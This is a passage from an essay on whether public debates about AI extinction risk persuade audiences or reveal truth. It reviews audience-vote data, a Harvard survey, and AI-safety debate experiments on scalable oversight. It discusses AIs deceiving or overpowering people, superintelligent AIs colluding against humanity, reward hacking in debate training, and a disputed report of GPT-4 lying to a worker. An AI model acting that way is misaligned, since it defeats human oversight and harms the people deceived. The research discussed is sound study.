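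An organiser can easily reduce this uncertainty by linking each person's two votes. The Soho Forum, a debate series, uses an app that discards the vote of anyone who votes only once. Its director, Gene Epstein, writes in *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results* that he still treats any margin under 5 percentage points as a tie, and that 14 of the first 60 debates were that close. Close results are also common at Intelligence Squared, where the two sides' swings were less than 10 points apart in 30 percent of the debates that Zhang and colleagues studied.

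### A matched survey at Harvard

The most detailed before-and-after figures on AI existential risk come from a talk and interview rather than a debate between opponents. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments gathered from colleagues and AI safety researchers. The audience asked questions at the end.

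*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares attendees' estimates of AI risk before and after the event. Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies develop it largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered both before and after. The main analysis leaves out another 40 who answered only before and 24 who answered only after.

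Among the 89, the mean estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people moved up, 6 moved down and 54 stayed in the same range. If each of the 35 changes had been equally likely to go up or down, at least 29 would have gone up only about once in 17,000 tries. So these 89 people's estimates almost certainly shifted, and matching the answers made it possible to show this with a small sample. The median went from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range. The paper describes this as a rise from 50 to 70, which makes the change sound larger than it was, because the median only had to cross from one range to the next.

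People who knew least about the subject moved most:

- Of the 15 who had heard a little about it, 9 moved up and none moved down, and their average estimate rose by 12 points.
- The 31 with moderate familiarity rose by an average of 10 points.
- The 32 who had heard a great deal rose by 3.
- None of the 10 self-described experts moved up and 2 moved down. That is too few to show that experts in general would become less worried.

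One would expect this gradient if the arguments were good and the experts had already taken them into account, or if the arguments were bad and the experts already knew what was wrong with them. Kestin and Soares point out that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, and take this as a sign that they had genuinely updated their beliefs. But a persuasive case for a false conclusion might also make listeners more confident. After about an hour, confidence had risen most among those who had known only a little beforehand.

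Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the paper, so he had an interest in finding that the event worked. The paper lists its main limitations, including that people may have felt pressure to give higher estimates after hearing a talk in favour of them. The survey was anonymous, which should have reduced that pressure. A bigger limitation for anyone interested in debates is that, although Kestin raised objections, nobody on stage was trying to persuade the audience that Soares was wrong.

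The survey also shows how much a swing depends on the resolution, even with the same people at the same event. The share who put the risk at 40 percent or more rose from 57 to 65 percent, so a vote on whether the risk was at least that high would have shown a swing of 8 points. The share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose only from 93 to 96 percent, because almost everyone agreed already, so a vote on that question would have shown a swing of 3 points.

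Votes also don't record a change of mind unless the person switches between for and against. A listener who goes from 90 percent sure of the motion to 55 percent sure casts the same vote twice, while one who goes from 51 to 49 counts as a convert. Robert Rosenkranz, the founder of Intelligence Squared US, told Drutman that people who hadn't changed their votes often said they were surprised to find the other side's arguments respectable.

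### Who comes, and how honestly they vote

People choose to attend these events, and those who do can be very unlike the public. Before Soares spoke, the Harvard audience already put the probability of extinction in the 40–60 percent range. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a nearly identical question was 5 percent. The audience also differed from Harvard undergraduates in general. About 40 percent of undergraduates in a 2024 survey agreed that the risk should be a global priority, compared with 93 percent of the audience. The surveys were taken at different times, and the probability question given to the audience asked them to assume that nobody interfered with AI companies, so self-selection doesn't explain the whole gap.

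A self-selected audience affects the swing by setting the starting share, which limits how far each side can move, and by determining how many people are open to persuasion. Packing the hall with supporters helps a side win on swing only if they hide their views in the first vote, because otherwise they count equally in both votes.

Some audience members misreport their views in the first vote to help their side. A supporter can vote for the other side before the debate and for their own side afterwards, which widens the gap between the two sides' swings by two votes. Voting "undecided" first widens it by one. In an audience of 400, five people using the first method would change the gap by 2.5 points. Before a Soho Forum debate on 8 December, the side against the resolution published a newsletter post proposing that readers do this. That side then won by 2.43 points.

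Epstein called the result "open to question" but doubted that the post had affected it, since only a handful of subscribers had read the post and they may not have attended. He also thinks tactical voters tend to cancel out because both sides have them. That seems plausible for a typical debate, but less so when one side has organised its supporters and the other hasn't. Counting only the people who vote twice doesn't exclude tactical voters, because they always vote twice.

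People can also misreport their views without trying to affect the result. A reader of Overcoming Bias suggested that some people vote "undecided" because it seems polite to appear neutral before hearing the arguments, and that people with unpopular views may be especially likely to do this. The less popular side would then gain votes after the debate from people who had agreed with it all along.

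### Whether the shift lasts

Kestin and Soares surveyed their audience again straight after the event, and Intelligence Squared also takes its second vote at the end of the evening, so neither set of figures can show whether people still held their new opinions a month later. Another reader of Overcoming Bias predicted that many would not. The reader argued that people leave a good debate confused and, if asked, favor whichever side's arguments they remember best. Judging the arguments properly takes time, so the reader proposed asking people again after a week or a month.

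Polling the same people again later would be a much better test of whether a debate about AI risk had changed anyone's mind. This is hard with anonymous polls because the organisers can't contact the voters again. An app like the Soho Forum's, which already matches each person's two votes, could presumably send them a third ballot.

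## What makes a side win, and whether truth helps

An audience vote shows which side gained support but not why. Two research teams have looked for the reasons in transcripts of Intelligence Squared debates. Nobody knows for certain which side was correct in those debates, so neither team could test whether being right helped. Other researchers have run experiments on questions with known answers, so they could count how often the correct side won.

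### Predicting winners from transcripts

Zhang and colleagues tracked how ideas moved between sides in the series' debates from 2006 to 2015. For each side, they found the 20 words that most distinguished its opening statements from its opponents'. In a debate on "Millennials don't stand a chance", these included "debt" and "boomer" for the side in favour, and "economy" and "volunteer" for the side against. They then measured how often each side used its own words and its opponents' words during the discussion. They also counted new points, meaning words that one side introduced during the discussion and the other side then used at least twice.

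Winners took up more of their opponents' new points than losers did. Debaters usually took up these points to attack them. In a random sample of 50 new points, at least two of three annotators thought the other side had challenged the point in 26 cases and supported it in 7. For example, in the Millennials debate, one side called young people "digital natives", and the other replied that Generation X had founded the companies that made them so.

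So audiences seem to reward speakers for responding to the other side. Goldman thought laypeople could use a similar sign, when one expert answers every point and the other doesn't. But the method only counts words, so a bad answer scores as well as a good one.

A statistical model using these measures picked the winner 63 percent of the time, or 65 percent when it used only the most predictive ones. Guessing would get 50 percent, and counting applause and laughter got 60 percent. The length of each side's speeches did not predict the winner. With about 105 debates, the margin of error on the 65 percent figure is about 9 percentage points, so the model is probably better than guessing but may not be better than counting applause and laughter.

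*Winning on the Merits* analyzed the content of the arguments as well as their language. Its model split each of 118 debates into topics, such as the execution of innocent people in a debate on the death penalty, and inferred whether each topic was strong or weak for each side. Content and language together predicted 73.7 percent of winners, compared with 66.1 percent for language alone, a difference of nine debates. Accuracy ranged from 67.8 to 73.7 percent across eight setups of the model.

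Winners used more strong topics than losers did. When winners changed the subject, they moved to a topic that was strong for them 61 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for losers.

The model learned what a strong topic looks like from the results of other debates, so "strong" here means something like "typical of winners", and the finding doesn't show that the better case tends to win. As a check, three annotators who didn't know the results read the arguments from 20 debates. On average, they rated 44 percent of topics as strong for the eventual winner and 30 percent as strong for the loser. They often disagreed, scoring 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. More importantly, they were rating how strong the arguments seemed, as the audience was, so an argument built on a false statistic could have impressed both.

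Even a model that predicted the winner of every debate would not show who was right. If audiences always voted for the funnier side, for example, a program could predict every winner by counting jokes.

Neither model used the first vote, which could explain some of the patterns. A team that starts far behind tends to gain votes anyway and may also have to spend more time answering objections.

### Televised election debates

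Studies of election debates can test whether debates change what people later do. Le Pennec and Pons (2023), in *How do Campaigns Shape Vote Choice?*, used surveys from 62 elections in 10 countries since 1952, with 253,000 observations and 56 televised debates. Interviewers asked different people on different days before each election how they intended to vote, then asked the same people afterwards how they had voted. If a debate helps people make up their minds, those interviewed just after it should vote as they said they would more often than those interviewed just before it.

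In the working paper, Le Pennec and Pons (2019) found no effect of the debates on vote choice, even though between 17 and 29 percent of voters made up their minds in the last two months of the campaign. They suggest that voters learn more from the media, activists and other citizens over the whole campaign.

This is a harder test than a vote at the end of the evening, because a change of mind that faded before polling day would not count. Switches in opposite directions cancelling out is also unlikely to explain the result, because the method should detect switches either way, as long as people kept to their new choice.

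The result may not fully apply to AI risk. Most voters have known the main parties for years, whereas many people at an AI debate are hearing the arguments for the first time, and in the Harvard survey the people who knew least changed their views most. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a swing in a live audience's opinion will last.

### Groups solving a logic puzzle

The most encouraging evidence that truth can win an argument comes from small groups working on a puzzle called the Wason selection task. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* describes the usual version, in which people see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7. They have to say which cards they would turn over to check the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

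The answer is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The 4 doesn't matter, because the rule allows a consonant behind an even number. Of the first 128 students to try the puzzle, 5 got it right and 59 chose A and 4.

Groups do much better. According to *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, 9 percent of people in one experiment solved the puzzle alone, and 70 percent of answers were correct after group discussion. In two other experiments, the success rate rose from 9 to 50 percent and from 20 to 63 percent.

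Unless the groups were very large, some of them must have found the answer by talking. If each person has a 9 percent chance of solving the puzzle alone, a group would need 13 members to have a 70 percent chance of including a solver. The researchers who reported the 70 percent result also concluded that people had reasoned together and hadn't just imitated each other or given in to pressure.

Discussion works here because anyone who has the answer can show why it's right. Once someone asks what would happen if there were an A behind the 7, the others can see this for themselves, however charming or confident the speaker is.

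*Due deference to denialism* argues that groups reason better than individuals only under some conditions. It adds that people examine claims they want to reject much more carefully than claims they want to accept. This could help a group with mixed opinions, because someone will have a motive to check each claim. But nobody in these groups had agreed in advance to defend a particular answer, whereas a speaker in a public debate has promised to defend one side all evening and would look foolish if they changed their mind halfway through.

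### Judges who hear two opposed debaters

AI safety researchers have run experiments that are closer to a public debate. They hope people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves by judging an argument between two systems. To test this, they choose questions with known answers, assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, and see which answer the judge picks.

The first results were discouraging. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. They then gave 194 online workers, who could see the story, 90 seconds to choose between two answers. Excerpts from the story made the workers more accurate, but adding the writers' arguments did not improve accuracy further.

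The arguments in that experiment did not respond to each other, so the researchers added rebuttals in a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). They gave 16 carefully selected judges up to five minutes for each judgment. The judges were right 72 to 73 percent of the time with arguments and 75 percent without. The difference was small enough to be chance, but there was no sign that debate helped.

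In both of those experiments, the judges could look through the story themselves, but in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid it from their judges. The debaters, most of whom had experience of competitive debating, could read the whole story and quote from it, and the software marked genuine quotations. Judges could ask questions and decide when to stop. They were right in 84 percent of 154 debates. When they heard from only one adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, they were right in 74 percent of cases.

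Judges gave about 25 wrong verdicts after debates, and many had more than one cause. A common cause was poor work by the honest debater, who had failed to use important evidence in 46 percent of these cases. In 38 percent, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side. Michael and colleagues attributed only 8 percent to the judge being swayed by rhetoric and style.

In Khan and colleagues' study, judges were right 88 percent of the time after debates between AI models and 78 percent of the time after hearing from a single AI adviser. In a further test with AI judges, accuracy fell when a single adviser became more persuasive but rose when both debaters did. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also found that accuracy rose as debaters got stronger.

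These experiments bear on the claim that debates reward skill more than truth. Skill on both sides helped the judges, and the danger came from a skilled speaker without an equally skilled opponent. Two excellent speakers might therefore give a more informative result than two mediocre ones, but only if the better speaker can point to better evidence, as these debaters could.

The high scores warrant caution because an adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time is a weak standard of comparison, and because debaters who can see a text hidden from the judge may help mainly by passing on pieces of it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* found that judges did better with debate than unaided when the debaters had a text the judges lacked, but results were mixed when both had the same information.

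Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, examined why debate helps in some cases and not others when nothing is hidden from the judge. An AI judge saw both a programming or logic problem and a proposed answer. Adding an AI critic helped in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairings, the judge tended to treat the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself, without checking it. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

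### People with opinions, and questions without a text

The judges in the story experiments had no reason to care about the answer. The human study in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* instead recruited judges who already had views on the topic, 34 with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and had AI debaters argue over factual claims with cited sources. Accuracy rose from 63 to 70 percent after a debate, and both groups improved by about 7 points. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 61 to 60 percent. Judges with mainstream views also switched from a right answer to a wrong one less often after a debate, in 9 percent of cases compared with 23 percent with one adviser.

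So debate can be useful despite prior opinions, at least when the debaters can cite sources. Two experiments from October 2026 gave judges less information and had much weaker results.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for several experiments on little-known developments in science and technology. About half began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Participants chose between two specific claims, read a short debate between AI models, and chose again.

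Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate, and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent with one adviser. The improvement after debate is large, but accuracy started below the 50 percent expected from guessing and ended not far above it. The debate percentages fit a group of 92 judges, and in a group that size, 57.6 percent could easily be luck. The experiment is good evidence that debate corrected some false beliefs, but weak evidence that it left people able to tell which side was right.

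Carro and colleagues also had some participants discuss the question in small groups after reading the debate. Accuracy was 63 percent before the discussion and 62 percent after it, so discussion did not help as it had on the card puzzle. This was probably because nobody could demonstrate the answer, so people could only repeat arguments the others had already read.

Combining people's votes worked better, and small groups reached 62.5 percent by simple majority. If 101 people each had a 57.6 percent chance of being right, and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right about 94 percent of the time. But people in a theatre all hear the same arguments, so many of them will make the same mistakes.

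*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested how much presentation matters. In the study, 369 people read AI debates about detective stories. One side accused the real culprit, the other accused an innocent suspect, and both had to stick to the facts of the story. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to make them longer, add jargon, include logical fallacies, or fix the judge's attention on something mentioned earlier.

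These changes moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval about 3 to 14), whether or not that side was correct. The experiment was too small to show which techniques worked. The figure may overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, and the longer arguments contained an extra reason as well as more words.

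Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. Speaking order may not be the cause of this gap. There were only four stories, and each had the same speaking order in every version, so two of the stories may have been easier.

More importantly, the judges were right only about half the time, even though both advocates had the same evidence and the story contained the correct answer. The judges had only the advocates' accounts to go on. Among those who explained their verdicts, judges who focused on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, and the rest 46 percent. Focusing on physical evidence may help, or careful readers may be more likely to do it.

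The table compares the human judges in these experiments.

| Experiment | What judges could check | Accuracy without a debate | Accuracy after a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, with rebuttals | The story itself, for a few minutes | 75% | 72–73% |
| Michael and colleagues | Verified quotations | 74% with one adviser | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Verified quotations | 60% unaided, 78% with one adviser | 88% |
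| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Cited sources | 63% beforehand | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Only the arguments | 41% beforehand | 58% |
| Liu and colleagues | Only the arguments | 50% by guessing | About 52% |

The studies used different questions and judges, so the table is not a controlled comparison. But judges were most accurate after debates in which they could trust the quotations, and least accurate when they had only the arguments. These accuracies correspond, in the earlier model with equally skilled debaters, to a t of about 2 for Khan and colleagues, 0.3 for Carro and colleagues and 0.1 for Liu and colleagues.

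### Which of these conditions a stage debate has

Four things seem to help the correct side win a debate: evidence listeners can check, an answer someone can demonstrate, enough time, and debaters of similar skill. A stage debate on AI risk has at most two of them.

Public debates about AI existential risk mostly lack evidence that listeners can check during the debate. They could look up the experiments and forecasts that speakers cite, but usually only after they have voted. Until then, they are in much the same position as the AI judges who treated a critic's objection as testimony.

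The main question also has no demonstrable answer, but a speaker could be shown to be wrong on stage about a smaller one, such as whether a current AI model can do a particular task.

When an answer is hard to demonstrate, attacking the other side may be easier than establishing the truth. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), AI debaters learned to point out mistakes much more easily than they learned to convince a judge of the right solution after an opponent had given a flawed one. If human debaters are similar, an audience could hear two effective attacks and still have little reason to believe either side.

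By word count, a stage debate has plenty of time. The Intelligence Squared debates that Zhang and colleagues studied average about 12,800 words, while the exchanges in Michael and colleagues' experiment averaged about 1,000. But those 1,000 words were about one question on one short story, and the judge, unlike a theatre audience, could reread them and ask for another round.

The audience at a stage debate also votes too soon after changing its mind. In a third of the wrong verdicts that Michael and colleagues examined, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing sides, so the debaters had no chance to answer the judge's latest reasoning. Similarly, someone who changes their mind during the closing statements of a stage debate votes a few minutes later, before the debaters can respond.

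Of these conditions, similar skill is the one an organiser can do most about. Researchers can match skill almost exactly by having two copies of the same AI model debate each other, but an organiser can only look for two people with comparable records. Even a good match would not make up for the lack of checkable evidence, since the debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiment were copies of one model and the judges' accuracy was still close to chance.

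## Why AI extinction risk is hard to argue on a stage

A theatre audience can check little of what it hears about any subject. AI extinction risk is harder to judge than most subjects, partly because the speakers often disagree about what the question means.

### A resolution without a number

The Munk resolution did not specify a probability, so the two sides could make claims on stage that didn't conflict. The forum post *Munk Debate on AI* quotes Tegmark as saying, "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent," and LeCun as calling the risk "negligible". A one-in-a-million risk, for example, would fit both descriptions.

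According to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, an automated summary of the recording, Tegmark argued in closing that even a small chance was enough reason to vote for the resolution. In an interview just before the debate, the moderator, Griffiths (2023), told Mitchell that the organisers had purposely set "a high bar". He was referring to how bad the outcome had to be (the end of civilisation, or damage it could never recover from), not how probable.

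A vote on such a resolution can change without anyone changing their estimate of the danger. Suppose the audience's estimates range evenly from 0 to 20 percent, and people vote for the resolution if their estimate is above some threshold. If the threshold is 1 percent, 95 percent vote in favour, and if it is 10 percent, half do. A rise in the threshold from just 6.6 to 7.2 percent would be enough to produce the fall from 67 to 64 percent at the Munk debate.

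### What the two teams argued

Tegmark described three ways AI could wipe people out. A very capable AI could pursue a goal that conflicts with human survival, much as people have driven species extinct by clearing forests for money. A person who wanted to kill as many people as possible could tell an obedient AI to do it. Or companies, armies and governments that relied on AI could outcompete those that didn't, until people no longer had any control or economic use.

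Bengio relied more on uncertainty. He told Griffiths that he didn't know when AI would surpass people, but that even 20 years would worry him because preparing takes so long. He compared the problem to climate change, where decades of warning had achieved little.

LeCun thought safety was an ordinary engineering problem. He argued that nobody had yet invented human-level AI, so asking how to make it safe was like asking how to make turbojets safe in 1930. He expected engineers to start with systems much less intelligent than people and improve them gradually. If the result couldn't be made safe, he said, "we're just not going to build it". He denied that intelligence brings a desire to dominate, and expected well-meaning people to have more powerful AI than malicious people would.

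Mitchell thought superhuman AI was too far off to be a threat. Language models learn from text and have no experience of acting in the world, and people had been wrongly predicting superintelligent machines since the 1950s. She considered misuse the only plausible route to catastrophe, but thought society's many layers of institutions and technology would keep misuse from going that far.

LeCun and Mitchell disagreed about a lot. He thought human-level AI might arrive fairly soon, and she didn't. Their disagreement probably didn't lose them votes, because a listener who accepted either case could reject the resolution. One viewer on Bengio and Tegmark's side thought the disagreement had even helped, by making LeCun look like the moderate on the stage.

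Some viewers thought the sceptics argued well. On the podcast MLST, Tim Scarfe and David Foster thought all the speakers were largely speculating, but their main objection was that Tegmark gave no credible mechanism for extinction. *Munk Debate on AI* defends LeCun's gradual approach to safety as possibly the most realistic one, and says it was a pity he had no partner who shared it. Another viewer, a sceptic about AI doom, thought LeCun made his case well and Bengio was the best of the four speakers. This viewer also thought Tegmark leaned on authority and annoyed people by repeatedly asking for probabilities.

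### How they talked past each other

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, wrote the most useful analysis of the debate. He thinks AI has more than a 10 percent chance of causing extinction within 50 years, so he isn't neutral, but most of his complaints apply to both teams.

One source of confusion was whether to count the work people will do to prevent a disaster when judging the risk, so LeCun and Bengio could have agreed on every fact and still voted differently. Fires rarely spread through cities because fire departments and fire codes stop them. An outside observer can call such fires a minor problem, but a fire chief has to think about them constantly. LeCun talked like the observer, while Bengio talked like the chief and said on stage that if LeCun was proposing solutions, there must be "a problem that needs to be fixed".

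The speakers also spent a lot of time on when superhuman AI might arrive and whether language models would lead to it, although the resolution mentioned neither. Byrnes argues that if astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit Earth in 2123, nobody would object to calling it an existential threat. One reader replied that several space agencies could publish independent calculations for a meteor, and that AI forecasts have nothing comparable. That's a good reason to be less sure about AI, but when superhuman AI arrives is still irrelevant to the resolution.

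All four speakers and the moderator also shifted from whether the risk exists to what governments should do about it. According to Video Highlight's summary, the sceptics argued that there was no demonstrable risk that would require a pause in development, and Tegmark argued that companies should have to prove their systems safe before releasing them. Byrnes points out that a person can think alcoholism is a big problem without wanting Prohibition back, and that he was weakly against a proposed ban on large training runs. Someone who believes in the danger but dislikes regulation may vote against the resolution and be counted with people who doubt the danger.

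Mitchell's argument that talk of extinction distracts from disinformation and bias has a related flaw. Byrnes says it assumes the resolution is false. If the risk is above 10 percent, it deserves attention even if other problems get less, and if it is vanishingly small, it deserves none. A reader objected that public attention is limited and people should set priorities. I agree, but that requires some idea of how large the risk is, which is what the debate was about.

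Finally, drawing on an older essay by Scott Alexander, Byrnes thinks both teams argued by association, linking a position to things the audience already likes or dislikes. Mitchell compared restricting AI because of speculative fears to restricting vaccines for the same reason. Tegmark compared AI companies that promise to regulate themselves to tobacco companies. Both comparisons have some content. Tobacco companies, for example, do show that an industry's assurances can be worthless. But a listener who hates tobacco companies could be won over without learning anything about AI.

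### Who has to prove what

The case for extinction risk takes longer to explain than the case against it. Griffiths told Bengio that he couldn't understand why an AI would want to harm people. Bengio began by saying "it's complicated", and then gave an argument with roughly these steps:

1. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to preserve itself, because it can't achieve the goal otherwise.
2. To preserve itself, it has a reason to control its surroundings, including people.
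3. People find it very hard to specify exactly what they want from a machine.
4. So a capable AI could pursue something slightly different from what they intended, and deceive or overpower them to get it.

LeCun's one-sentence answer is that people will build machines "to be subservient to us", with no desire to dominate. This sounds simpler than it is, because someone has to work out how to build them that way. LeCun told Griffiths that he had a potential solution but that nobody had built it, "so we don't know if it works". The viewer who was sceptical of AI doom thought LeCun had misled the audience a little by not making this clear on stage.

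A sceptic can defeat a chain of reasoning by breaking one step, and this is partly fair. To use invented numbers, if an argument has five steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of being right given the ones before it, the conclusion has only a 33 percent chance. But Tegmark offered three routes to disaster, any one of which would be enough. If each route has five such steps, and the routes share the first step (someone builds superhuman AI) but are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is about 64 percent. A sceptic who completely refuted one route would look like the winner of the debate, but the total would fall only to 52 percent. Mitchell's doubts about superhuman AI could be more damaging, because all three routes depend on it. Halving the chance of that step would halve the total.

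Each team also thought the other had the burden of proof. Tegmark asked for extraordinary evidence that AI was *not* a threat, while Mitchell wanted scientific evidence before anyone called it a threat.

I think how much a low probability of extinction should count in a debate depends on what the audience is voting on. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which can justify precautions but not the belief that the disaster will happen. An argument based only on the size of the stakes would apply to any catastrophe someone can imagine, so the pessimists still need evidence that AI extinction is more plausible than other imagined catastrophes.

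### Stories that outrun the evidence

Sceptics also complain of unequal terms, because a frightening story can persuade people far beyond the evidence for it. Mitchell gave Griffiths the example of a New York Times report that GPT-4 had hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep machines out of websites, and lied to the worker. Most people who heard that story will never hear Mitchell's correction. She looked into it and found that GPT-4 couldn't access the web. By her account, a person had guided it with prompts, suggested using a worker from the hiring site TaskRabbit, and typed everything in.

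Adding detail to a story makes it more convincing, even though it can only make the story less probable. For example, an AI is less likely to kill everyone with an engineered virus than to kill everyone by some means. If pessimists on stage don't give a specific scenario, they sound as if they are asking for faith that a clever enough machine would find a way, but if they do give one, the audience may treat any flaw in it as a flaw in the whole case. Viewers of the Munk debate made both complaints. Bengio compromised by saying that people could disagree about how a disaster would unfold and still accept that very powerful AI was dangerous.

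### Arguments from different histories

Another problem with the 2011 debate at Jane Street was that Yudkowsky and Hanson relied on different kinds of evidence. In *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, which covers only Yudkowsky's side, he compared chimpanzees with humans. He said that their brains have almost the same areas and that five million years is too short for evolution to have redesigned much, yet chimpanzees play almost no part in the economy. He concluded that a small improvement in a mind's design can enormously increase what it can do, so the first AI to cross a similar threshold could quickly surpass everyone else. He admitted that this was "trying to reason from one sample".

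Hanson prefers to argue from economic growth. In a 2013 restatement of his position, he counts only three sudden and lasting jumps in growth over the last few million years: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Dozens of other factors came and went in that time without causing one. An AI that can redesign itself would be a new factor, but most new factors don't transform the world. He also argues that the gains from each jump have been more evenly spread than those from the one before.

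Hanson and Yudkowsky could both be right about their facts. They disagreed about which history is the better guide to AI, and neither could have settled that by presenting another fact on stage. In their written debate, Hanson had put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 percent, and Yudkowsky at more than 10 percent.

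### Hotz and Yudkowsky find a crux

Yudkowsky's 2023 debate with George Hotz came closer to identifying what the speakers disagreed about. Hotz wrote the next day that he was glad they had reached an "empirical point of disagreement". They disagreed about whether superintelligent AIs could cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players each choose once whether to cooperate with the other or betray them. Each player does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both betray than if they both cooperate.

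Whether AIs can make reliable deals with each other matters because Hotz expected a world with many competing AIs. They could combine against humanity if such deals are possible, but otherwise they may be too busy fighting each other to do so. Yudkowsky thought they would be clever and motivated enough to find a way to cooperate. Hotz was 99 percent sure that this was impossible for complex systems with limited time.

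Yudkowsky's institute had shown that some simple programs can cooperate if they can read each other's source code. Hotz replied that practical AIs couldn't prove such things about each other, and that no sensible negotiator would hand over its code. Afterwards, readers pointed to later papers that extend the result to programs with limited computing power. Others objected that an AI couldn't be sure a rival was running the code it had handed over. The debate did find a crux, but a listener would have needed to know a lot of mathematical logic to judge who was right.

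After the debate, Hotz still expected the rise of thinking machines to be "slow and predictable". One listener, who had expected human-level AI in one to three years, found him convincing enough to change that forecast to about ten. People closer to Yudkowsky's view complained that Hotz, as the challenger, had chosen what to attack while Yudkowsky had to defend a fixed position.

Hotz's post also contains a calculation that is much easier to check on a page than in a livestream. He estimates that the world's machines have 2 zettaflops of computing power (a zettaflop is 10²¹ calculations per second) and that human brains have 160,000. Machines would need about 16 more doublings to catch up, which would take about 65 years at Hotz's assumed rate of one doubling every four years. But he gets four years by dividing the 2 zettaflops by annual production of 0.5, while also assuming that production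 grows along with the total. Growth of 25 percent a year doubles the total in about three years, which shortens the estimate to about 50 years. With a doubling every year, it would be about 16. The "slow" part of his conclusion depends almost entirely on the doubling time.

### Four claims, checked in December 2026

No vote in 2011 or 2023 could test a prediction about later years, but we can now compare some of the speakers' predictions with what happened. Yudkowsky made his on stage, and the other three speakers made theirs to Griffiths just before the Munk debate.

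Yudkowsky's 2011 claim that building AI is not a matter of throwing "warm computers at the problem" looks wrong so far. He pictured a small team with a few deep insights, and a first working AI that ran on a two-gigahertz processor. The strongest models of December 2026 come from large companies that spend enormous sums on computing. Bengio told Griffiths in 2023 that the recent advances "were just due to scaling up computing and data size". Yudkowsky also said that about ten more major insights were needed, but nobody can check that without an agreed way to count insights.

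Hanson's expectations have a mixed record too. According to a summary published alongside his restatement, he thought digital copies of human brains would probably come before hand-coded AI. Nobody has made a working copy of a human brain, and today's leading models learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. But several companies have models of similar strength, which fits his picture of many competitors better than that of a lone team in a basement.

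In 2023, Tegmark said many people thought superhuman AI would arrive "in two years, or maybe even next year". Those people were wrong, at least by Tegmark's own definition of superhuman AI as better than people at all jobs. By December 2026, AI had solved famous open problems in mathematics, but it still fell short of good professionals at plenty of other work. Tegmark was reporting other people's forecasts, so he wasn't strictly wrong, but a listener would still have come away thinking the danger was about two years off.

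In 2023, Mitchell predicted that AI wouldn't soon be autonomous enough to "replace every aspect of what we do". This has held up, although the word "every" makes it a very safe prediction. Her reason has held up less well. She argued that people are a big part of what AI does, as in the CAPTCHA story, where a person had to type everything in. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, without anyone prompting each step. This makes them harder to describe as just tools, though it doesn't show that they have desires, which she also denied.

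In June 2023, LeCun predicted that language models of the current type would disappear within five years. That deadline hasn't passed, but the prediction looks poor. Three and a half years later, the leading AI systems are still language models, and they can do much of the reasoning and planning that he said such models couldn't. Digital Watch's *Debating Technology* (2025) reports that at a town hall in 2025 he expected better systems to replace them within three to five years, which could be as late as 2030, two years after his original deadline.

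LeCun told Griffiths that language models are "intrinsically unsafe", and that this would remain true if scaling them up led to human-level intelligence. He was optimistic partly because he expected something more controllable to replace them first. If that prediction is wrong, his argument becomes a reason to take the risk of extinction more seriously.

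## What accepting or refusing a debate says about status

Many challenges to debate are refused, and onlookers have to decide what the refusal means. Challengers usually say that the other person is afraid of losing. The second claim is that a refusal has more to do with the relative status of the two people.

### Why sharing a stage can cost the better-known speaker

The argument for that claim has four steps:

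1. Organisers usually pair speakers of similar standing, so an audience has some reason to assume that two people on the same stage are peers.
2. An audience that assumes this will think more of the lesser-known speaker than it did before, and less of the better-known one.
3. It will do so whoever argues better, because the pairing itself is the evidence.
4. So the lesser-known person gains something just by getting a yes, and the better-known person loses something by giving one.

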